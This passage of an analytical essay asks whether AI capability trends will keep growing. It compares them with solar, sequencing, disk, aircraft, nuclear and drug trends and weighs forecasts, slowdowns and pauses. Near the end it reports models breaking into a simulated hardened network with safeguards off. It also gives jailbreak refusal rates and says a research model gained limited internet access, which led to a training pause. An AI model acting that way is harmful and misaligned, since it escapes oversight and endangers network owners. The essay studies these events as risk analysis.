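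After two years the narrower range runs from about four working days to most of a working year. After ten years its upper end is about 130,000 times its lower end. The central forecast for 2036 is more than 3,000 years of work. Nobody could time a person on a task that long, so the unit is meaningless by then. The formula also allows horizons to shrink, just as it allows costs to rise, but the horizon of the best model so far can't shrink, so the 9 hours in the first row should be 16.

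METR's shorter doubling time of 131 days, measured since 2023, would give about 760 hours in May 2028, which is inside both ranges. Its 89-day doubling time, measured since 2024, would give about 4,700 hours, which is inside only the wider range.

The uncertainty looks much smaller when expressed in dates. Lifland requires a superhuman coder to handle tasks that take ten years, or 20,000 hours. The central forecast reaches that length in late 2031. The narrower range puts the date between late 2029 and mid-2036, and the wider range puts it between about the start of 2029 and 2043. When a quantity grows this fast, even a huge uncertainty about its level shifts the date by several years. That difference matters much more to the dated version of the scaling premise than to the eventual one. But all these dates assume that the average growth rate never changes.

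Published ranges for AI trends often leave out part of this uncertainty. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits a straight line to the logarithm of METR's horizons and extends it to tasks that take a working day, week, month and year. To get a range, it repeats the fit on 10,000 random selections of the models, which it acknowledges accounts for the choice of models but not the choice of tasks. The range also omits the build-up of future shocks, because a straight-line fit treats deviations from the line as temporary. These shocks are the larger source of error when the forecast covers a shorter period than the record.

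### Trends that held and trends that bent

Solar panels are the best example of a trend that held. According to Farmer and Lafond, a watt of capacity cost $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013. From 1980 the price fell by about 10% a year. It rose for a few years in the 2000s, when refined silicon was scarce, and then fell again. Governments in Japan, Germany and China supported demand while panels were still expensive, and factories could keep improving because they made the same small product in enormous numbers.

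Farmer and Lafond's central forecast implied that solar panels would cost about $0.27 a watt in 2024. By the end of that year, Chinese manufacturers, who had built too many factories, were selling them for about $0.10 a watt, or roughly $0.07 in 2013 dollars. That was far below the central forecast but still inside the 95% range. The method correctly predicted that prices would fall and correctly indicated that the exact price was hard to predict.

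The cost of sequencing a human genome broke from its trend twice, in opposite directions. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* puts it at $95 million in September 2001 and about $500 in 2022. If it had halved every two years, it would have been about $74,000 in 2022. The National Human Genome Research Institute, which compiled the figures, dates the downward break to January 2008, when its sequencing centres replaced the older Sanger method with machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments at once. The cost fell by at least three-quarters within the year.

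The fall in sequencing costs later slowed. Grant reports in *Price Drop for Sequencing Slows* that the cost rose by 12% between April and October 2012. Illumina (2025), which makes most of the machines, gives prices of about $20,000 in 2010, $1,000 in 2015 and $200 in 2025. The price therefore fell by 45% a year until 2015 and by 15% a year after that.

Part of the reason may be weak competition. Hall (2014), in *It's only human*, complained that Illumina sold its $1,000-genome machine only in sets of ten, for $10 million, and allowed customers to sequence only human DNA. Watson (2014), in *Illuminating the future of DNA sequencing*, pointed out that the human-only restriction came from the licence, not the technology. In February 2026 a rival, Element Biosciences, announced a machine that could sequence a genome for $100, according to Human Progress' *San Diego Startup Goes Toe to Toe With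 Gene Sequencing Giant Illumina* (2026).

Growth in the storage density of hard disks slowed as they ran into physical limits. The first hard disk, in 1956, stored about 2,000 bits per square inch, and by about 2020 disks stored more than a trillion. Density grew by about 60% a year for much of the 1990s, and faster still around 2000, but by only about 10% a year in the 2010s. Over a decade, density rises 110-fold at 60% a year, compared with 2.6-fold at 10%.

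A disk stores each bit in a group of magnetic grains. If the grains are too small, heat can flip their magnetisation and erase the data. Harder magnetic materials resist this, but a normal recording head cannot write to them. Manufacturers solved the problem by heating each spot with a laser while writing to it, but the technique took decades to develop. Meanwhile, flash memory replaced disks in phones and most laptops, and yearly disk sales fell from about 650 million in 2010 to under 150 million in 2023.

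Aircraft speed stopped rising mainly because few people would pay to fly faster. A DC-3 airliner cruised at about 300 km/h in 1936, and a Boeing 707 at about 900 km/h in 1958. Airliners still fly at about that speed. Drag rises sharply near the speed of sound, so flying faster takes much more fuel. Concorde, which entered service in 1976, flew at twice the speed of sound, but it burned about as much fuel across the Atlantic as a Boeing 747 carrying four times as many people. The United States had also banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise. Airlines retired Concorde in 2003.

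The official speed record for aeroplanes rose from 204 km/h in 1913 to 3,530 km/h in 1976, when an American SR-71 spy plane set the record that still stands. If the record had kept doubling at the same average pace, it would now be about 34,000 km/h, faster than a satellite in low orbit.

Nuclear power became more expensive as countries built more of it, the opposite of what Wright's law predicts. Farmer and Lafond report that the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States generally doubled or tripled, and that for decades experts' forecasts were too low by about a factor of three. Of the 66 technologies they studied, only nuclear electricity and crude oil became more expensive on average.

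Regulators required more safety equipment as they learned about the risks, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and builders often had to change a plant's design during construction. Electricity demand also grew more slowly after 1973, and American utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors, so builders had fewer chances to learn by repetition. South Korea, which built similar reactors one after another, reported stable or falling construction costs, so the American increases were not inevitable. Britain's Hinkley Point C plant, which was due to open in 2023, is still under construction.

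Drug discovery has also become less efficient. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a roughly 80-fold fall. They called this Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards. They blamed several causes, including stricter regulators and the difficulty of improving on the good, cheap drugs that already exist. The decline stopped around 2010 and efficiency has since recovered slightly.

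Drug researchers' techniques improved enormously over the same period. DNA sequencing became many thousands of times cheaper between 2001 and 2022, but the number of new drugs per dollar did not rise nearly as much, because companies still had to test each drug on people for years to find out whether it worked.

### Why trends changed, and what carries over to AI

Most of these trends changed for more than one reason, so several of them appear more than once in the table.

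| Cause | Cases | Closest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | Disk density; drag on aircraft | The floor of the loss curve; limits on the energy efficiency of chips |
| Lost demand | Supersonic airliners; American nuclear plants | Revenue too low to repay the cost of data centres |
| Regulation | Nuclear plants; supersonic flight over land; drug trials | Licensing, or an agreed limit on training |
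| Rising cost of research | Drug discovery | Experiments that need ever more compute |
| Replacement by another technology | Flash memory for disks; new sequencing machines for the Sanger method | Reasoning models trained with RL |

When a new technology replaces an old one, a trend can speed up or end, depending on how people define the trend. The density of hard disks stagnated, but people who wanted to store data in a small space could buy flash memory. The cost of Sanger sequencing no longer mattered once a better method existed. The scaling premise is about the ability of AI systems made by any method, so it would still hold if better methods replaced today's.

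Physical limits were rarely the only reason a trend slowed. Engineers could build aircraft that flew at three times the speed of sound, but airlines had no use for them. The speed record kept rising for 18 years after the 707 entered service because governments paid for faster military aircraft. Arguments about AI catastrophe depend on the most capable system rather than the typical one, so the speed record is a closer comparison than the speed of airliners. But customers and investors have paid for most of the leading AI models, which are expensive. If that money ran out, a government would have to take over the spending for the best models to keep improving at the same pace.

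Drug discovery shows that cheaper inputs don't always produce more results. In AI, measured ability has so far risen along with compute, but that could change if progress came to depend on slow experiments outside the computer. Such dependence is more likely in biology or robotics than in programming, where a model can test its work in seconds.

### Falling costs and growing abilities

Farmer and Lafond studied only unit costs, and Nagy and colleagues required each technology's record to use the same unit throughout. A watt of solar capacity in 2013 did the same job as a watt in 1980. Arguments for AI catastrophe, by contrast, depend on AI systems doing things that no earlier system could do at any price.

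A technology's cost and performance can follow quite different paths. The first practical silicon solar cell, made in 1954, turned about 6% of sunlight into electricity. Good panels now convert about 23%, and physics limits an ordinary silicon cell to about 29%. The price has fallen more than 2,000-fold while efficiency has risen only about fourfold, so a forecast of efficiency based on the price trend would have greatly overestimated it.

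The AI trend most like the ones in these studies is the price of a fixed level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures this by fitting

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(performance) + β₂ × t

where the price is what it costs to run a model on a benchmark, performance is its score and t is time. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price for models with the same score. This price could keep falling for decades without any model gaining a new ability. Cheaper models would put existing abilities within reach of more people, which matters for misuse, but a fall in price alone would not carry the best system across a danger threshold that it had not already reached. It could help indirectly, by letting developers afford more training or let models reason for longer.

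A time horizon measures growing ability, but Nguyen and Fithian point out that it is a statistical estimate, not a physical quantity like those behind Moore's law. A tenfold fall in the price of solar panels saves a buyer 90% whatever the starting price, but equal multiples of the time horizon are not equal gains in ability. There is therefore much less support for applying Farmer and Lafond's formula to AI ability than to costs, and the ranges in the worked example are probably too narrow.

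### The technologies missing from the data

The studies also leave out most failures. Their datasets include only technologies with years of recorded costs, and a technology that never becomes useful seldom has such records. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that the breakthrough technologies picked by MIT's magazine *Technology Review* were poor forecasts. AI has already been improving for years and has more than a billion users, so the high failure rate of new technologies is weak evidence about AI.

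Farmer and Lafond introduced another bias by dropping 13 technologies, a fifth of their collection, because they had not improved enough. They could see the complete records, but a forecaster in 1970 could not have known that nuclear power would be one of the 13. Dropping them probably has little effect on the error formula, which works for technologies with any drift, including none. But the remaining 53 cannot be used to estimate how often a promising technology stops improving.

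Chemicals and metals account for 39 of the 53 technologies, and many of the chemical records come from a book published in 1972. They therefore end just before the first oil crisis, which began in 1973 and would have broken many of the trends at once by sharply raising the price of the raw material for many of these products. The leading AI developers are also exposed to shared shocks, because they buy chips from a few suppliers and depend on the same investors.

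## Which breakdowns would undercut the premise

AI progress could slow for the same reasons that progress slowed in aircraft speed, disk density and nuclear construction, but a slowdown would not necessarily defeat an argument for catastrophe. The effect on the argument depends on whether the slowdown delays dangerous ability or caps it, and on whether the argument needs that ability to arrive eventually, by some date, or before safeguards are ready.

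### Five ways growth could fail

| Breakdown | What people would see | Delay or ceiling | Version of the premise it damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss stops falling as compute grows | Large training runs end well above the loss forecast from small ones, whatever recipe developers try | Delay, unless RL and longer reasoning stall too | Dated |
| Loss keeps falling but ability stops rising | Losses match their forecasts while scores stay flat, even on new tests with room for improvement | Delay if another training method works, otherwise a ceiling | Dated; all three if no other method works |
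| Inputs stop growing | Companies cut chip orders, and the largest training runs stay the same size | Delay, possibly a very long one | Dated; also safeguards, if researchers use the extra time |
| Progress stays confined to tasks that a program can check | Scores in code and mathematics climb while experts keep rejecting open-ended work | Ceiling on some abilities | All three, but only for arguments that need the missing abilities |
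| Governments or companies stop on purpose | Halted training runs, legal limits, idle or diverted chips | Delay for as long as the stop lasts | Dated and safeguards; eventual only if the stop is permanent and worldwide |

Something like the first breakdown has already happened once. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly fell between 2023 and late 2025. Caputo (2025), writing during this period in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, used "pretraining frontier" to mean the most ability that developers can get from pretraining alone with the resources they have. Caputo expected companies to keep improving their models by other means, especially longer reasoning, and they did.

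Caputo's main concern was regulation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, set a threshold of 10²⁶. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶, so the American threshold would not have covered some of the most capable models. If pretraining stalls, dangerous ability may arrive later, but safeguards that rely on measuring compute will also work less well, so the safeguards version of the premise could be as strong as before.

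The second breakdown would be hard to recognise because scores also stop rising when a benchmark becomes too easy. Researchers would need harder tests to tell the two causes apart. On OpenAI's loss chart, Jakub Pachocki expects further abilities at a loss of about 0.70. If models reached that loss and a year of testing found no new abilities, that would be good evidence of a break, though researchers might still not have found the right test.

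The fourth breakdown matters more for some catastrophes than for others. A program can check whether a network break-in worked, but it can't check the strategy and persuasion that Carlsmith's first premise requires. Progress might also not stay confined to tasks that a program can check, because many other tasks eventually produce a clear result, as when a business plan succeeds or fails within a few years. Models could learn from such results, but far more slowly than from software tests that take seconds.

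### A threshold ten doublings away

Suppose that the danger threshold is ten doublings above a time horizon of 16 hours, the minimum that METR gave for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. The threshold is then 16,384 hours, or about eight years of one person's work. At a constant pace,

time to the threshold = number of doublings × doubling time

Growth that levels off needs another formula. Let N be the number of doublings completed after t months, and M the number at which growth would eventually stop. If the first doublings come at a rate of one every four months and the pace then falls in proportion to the distance remaining,

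N(t) = M × (1 − e^(−t/(4M)))

The table applies these formulas from May 2026. The dated version here requires the threshold to fall by the end of 2030, and the safeguards version assumes adequate safeguards will be ready in January 2034. Both dates are arbitrary.

| Growth of the time horizon | Threshold crossed | Eventual version | Dated version | Safeguards version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 4 months | September 2029 | True | True | True |
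| Doubles every 4 months until May 2028, then every 12 | May 2032 | True | False | True |
| Levels off towards 12 doublings | July 2033 | True | False | True |
| Doubles every 12 months | May 2036 | True | False | False |
| Levels off towards 8 doublings | Never | False | False | False |

Tripling the doubling time delays the date when the system crosses the threshold by almost seven years, but the system still crosses it eventually. The ceiling at 12 doublings is also a real breakdown of the trend, but the system still crosses the threshold before the safeguards are ready. Only the ceiling at eight doublings removes the premise altogether, because growth stops before the system reaches the threshold.

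Forecasters could not tell these two ceilings apart early on. The horizon on the path to the higher ceiling would be only 11% longer than the other after one year and about 40% longer after two. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so differences of this size could not be detected. Forecasters might correctly detect that progress was slowing without knowing whether it would stop in time.

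A slower pace also makes uncertainty about the threshold matter more. If the threshold is 15 doublings away instead of ten, the trend reaches it 20 months later with doublings every four months, but five years later with doublings every twelve months.

### Forecasts of slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown in compute would delay longer time horizons. Their model has two equations:

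Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments speed up research, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute grows at a steady rate, the growth of A settles at λ/β times the growth of E. Both the horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and from this Whitfill and colleagues derive

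growth rate of Y = c × growth rate of total research compute

where c is a constant. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the larger models used more compute but nearly the same algorithms. The time horizon rose roughly as a power of compute over about four orders of magnitude, becoming about 2.8 times as long with each tenfold increase in compute. The curve flattened somewhat at the top. They do not regard two families as decisive evidence.

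Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. In their forecast, models reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability they reach it seven years late. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown begins. When they allowed for diminishing returns to compute, even a one-week horizon was delayed by seven years instead of two.

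Progress in 2026 has already made the baseline look too slow. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. Even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, models would reach it around May 2028. At one doubling every four months, they would reach it in mid-2027, before compute growth slows in OpenAI's projection, so the slowdown would delay only longer milestones. The recent speed-up is also some evidence against the claim that the horizon grows in proportion to compute, because most of the 2026 Claude models used little training compute. However, the model behind that claim also counts compute for experiments, which companies rarely disclose.

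The same equations show what would happen if compute stopped growing. With E fixed,

A(t) = A₀ × (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

where g is the growth rate of A when the freeze begins. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have been improving 3.5-fold a year, and they cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. If λ is 1, these figures imply that the horizon would only triple in the first ten years of a freeze, from 16 hours to about 50. Ten doublings would take seven million years. The equation contains no ceiling, but for any practical purpose a freeze would impose one.

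That result depends on treating compute as the only input to research. An extended version of the model adds researchers as a second input. If their number kept growing 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's staff recently has, the horizon would eventually double about every five years despite the freeze, and ten doublings would take about half a century. No company could hire people at that rate for so long, so AI systems would have to do the research. Whitfill and colleagues deliberately exclude an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips, so their forecasts of how long a compute slowdown would delay AI apply only if no such explosion happens.

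### Where a plateau would leave today's models

A plateau in AI progress protects people only from abilities that lie above it. OpenAI's safety framework defines a danger threshold for cybersecurity, called "Critical", which a model can reach in either of two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Early tests of GPT-6 Astra could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

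The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, then tested the model on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had not planted a way in. It thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating of both models.

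The models started without a login and had to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password in the company's research division. They designed experiments, built their own tools and combined what they learned from different machines. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

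The result doesn't show that the models could do the same to any company. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a mistake in a router's settings let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI intended. The network was small and used no cloud services, which is unusual today. In September the security company Irregular had found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect average score for simulated network attacks but only 52% for avoiding detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The models' success in AISI's test is compatible with the limits Irregular found, because Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no defenders who could respond to an intrusion.

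Even with these reservations, if progress had stopped on 1 December 2026, people would still have to deal with models that can break into some hardened networks for a few hundred dollars. A plateau would come too late to undercut an argument whose threshold for danger is that capability. Most arguments about extinction or permanent loss of control have a higher threshold, and a plateau could still keep models from reaching it.

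METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report.

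If AI models pose little risk mainly because their abilities are limited, that reason will disappear as their abilities grow, and something else will have to replace it. This is the clearest case in which the scaling premise affects a current safety judgement. Abilities may not have to grow much further before their limits stop being a reason for low risk. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale".

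### Stopping on purpose

In 2026 OpenAI twice paused some of its training. Axios reported a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, announced on 18 August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, then resumed with tighter containment.

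These pauses show that the trend depends on decisions people can change within days, but they are weak evidence that people will change the trend much. At METR's 131-day doubling time, even a complete halt of 11 days delays progress by less than a tenth of a doubling. The delay may also be shorter than the pause itself, because researchers keep thinking and new chips keep arriving, and the company can use the ideas and chips when it resumes.

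Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more lasting restraint in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Governments would gain the power to block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The wait would slow progress from human researchers and more chips only slightly, but it could greatly slow a feedback loop in which AI systems improve their successors. If each round of improvement took a month and doubled efficiency, efficiency would rise 4,096-fold in a year. A 60-day wait after every round would reduce that gain to 16-fold, and a 90-day wait would reduce it to eightfold. These figures assume that every leading developer complies and that none avoids the rule by taking many small steps.

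Amodei's own company, Anthropic, has so far accelerated. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts Amodei's calls to slow down with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays further criticisms by the AI-safety advocate Nathan Calvin. These include deals for $500 billion of compute and a revised safety policy that dropped the company's unilateral commitment to slow or stop if it could not show that risks were under control. Amodei replied that the compute deals were ordinary business that predated the call for pacing, that the policy needed flexibility, and that Anthropic's strategy works much better if the company stays at the frontier.

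His reply helps explain why the trend has been hard to stop from inside the industry. A company that thinks its influence depends on leading has a reason to keep up with its rivals even while it asks everyone to slow down. A rule binding all the companies would remove that reason. To defeat the eventual version of the premise, the rule would have to cover every country able to train such models and last indefinitely.

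Successfully stopping AI development also might not refute the premise. Most published forecasts, including those of Lifland and colleagues, assume no deliberate slowdown. If governments banned further training because they believed the forecasts, AI would not reach the threshold, but it might still have done so without the ban. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, want the condition in their book's central claim never to be met.

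### Several routes to the same ability

People who accept that every trend here could break can still make a strong case for the scaling premise. It doesn't require any particular trend to continue, because developers want useful systems and will change methods when one stops working. They moved from pretraining to RL and longer reasoning, and AI-assisted research may supply the next method. The human brain also shows that a physical system can do science, form strategies and persuade people using about 20 watts. Unless brains have something that engineers can never reproduce or surpass, it would be a remarkable coincidence if AI stopped for good just below the human level.

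Having several routes makes total failure less likely, but by less than multiplying their separate chances of failure suggests. If three routes each had an independent 50% chance of failing, all three would fail only 12.5% of the time. But they share investors, chip suppliers and regulators. If there is also a 20% chance of a shock that blocks all of them, the chance that all three fail rises to 30% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125). Shared shocks, such as a collapse in funding, are more likely to cause a long delay than a permanent ceiling, so they weaken a forecast for a particular date more than a claim that the same thing will happen eventually.

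The brain is evidence that human-level ability is possible, but we can't infer from it when engineers will achieve that ability or at what cost. Similarly, the Sun is evidence that nuclear fusion releases energy, yet engineers have been trying to build a commercial fusion plant since the 1950s. The brain also isn't direct evidence for abilities far above the human level, on which some catastrophe arguments depend. However, many fast copies of a human-level system might together achieve a great deal that no person could.

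Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, come closest to accepting this reply while rejecting the conclusions others draw from it. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take automated AI research seriously. But they do not assume that it ends in superintelligence, and they expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, which is the fourth breakdown in the table.

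Kapoor and colleagues' argument from slow adoption is strong against the view that an AI able to do every job would transform the economy at once, because hospitals, courts and factories change slowly. It is weaker against catastrophes that don't need such organisations to cooperate. An attacker can use a model to break into a network whether or not the victim has adopted AI, while the victim's defences may well depend on slow procurement and maintenance. Kapoor and colleagues see this danger and call society's resilience the most neglected defence. The central question, which slow adoption doesn't settle, is whether a system could become dangerous inside a laboratory or in the hands of a few people before the wider world had adapted to it.

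The researcher Ege Erdil mainly disputes the dates in short forecasts. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. If full automation required only the ten doublings of the worked example, the time horizon would have to double about every 16 months to reach it at the start of 2040, compared with about every six and a half months since 2019. A forecaster with a median of 2040 must therefore expect the trend to slow greatly, or think that full automation requires abilities that the time horizon does not measure. The second view is quite plausible, since most jobs are messier than METR's tasks.

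A 2040 median would undercut a confident forecast of full automation by 2030, but it supports the claim that full automation will happen eventually. Even for the near term, a one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion within about two years is not reassuring if safeguards need longer than that. Neither Erdil nor Kapoor and colleagues argue that AI will permanently remain below human level, so the several-routes reply still holds against both, though it can't establish a date.

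This flexibility also makes the eventual version very hard to refute. Suppose someone is 95% sure that the threshold is reachable and thinks that, if it is, there is a 10% chance of crossing it each year. After ten years without a crossing, they should still be 87% sure that it is reachable, and after 20 years, 70% sure. The strongest evidence against it would be a long plateau in which no method produced new abilities even though money, chips and research kept growing. A plateau caused by a lack of money or by a ban would be much weaker evidence about what is possible.

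### Breaks upward

A lasting speed-up is as good evidence as a slowdown that a scaling trend is not a law, though critics of scaling forecasts usually have a slowdown in mind. If ability over time followed a law, its slope would not have doubled at Anthropic, and long-run rates would have forecast 2026 better. But a speed-up also brings the threshold closer and leaves less time to prepare, so it strengthens the worry about speed even though it weakens the forecasters' claim to precision.

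An unreliable trend can be more dangerous than a reliable one. Suppose the threshold is ten doublings away and safeguards will take four years. If the doubling time is certain to stay at six months, AI reaches the threshold in five years, after the safeguards are ready. Now suppose the doubling time is equally likely to be three months or twelve. The average arrival time rises to more than six years, but there is an even chance that AI reaches the threshold in two and a half years, before the safeguards are ready. Uncertainty about the trend lowers the risk only if the safeguards would otherwise be too late. If they needed eight years, for example, the same uncertainty would turn certain failure into an even chance of success.

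Safeguards have been improving quickly too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That cuts the failure rate nearly fivefold, to 8.5%. But between the same two models, the success rate on Zero Energy rose from zero to 100% of completed runs. And at an 8.5% failure rate, an attacker who could make 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts across conversations, so the true figure could be much lower. As a model's abilities grow, its safeguards have to keep improving to give the same protection.

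Outsiders may also learn about an upward break late. Anthropic said it redacted parts of the METR assessment to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a legitimate reason, especially for anyone who wants to slow the race, but the redactions leave governments less able to judge how much time remains.
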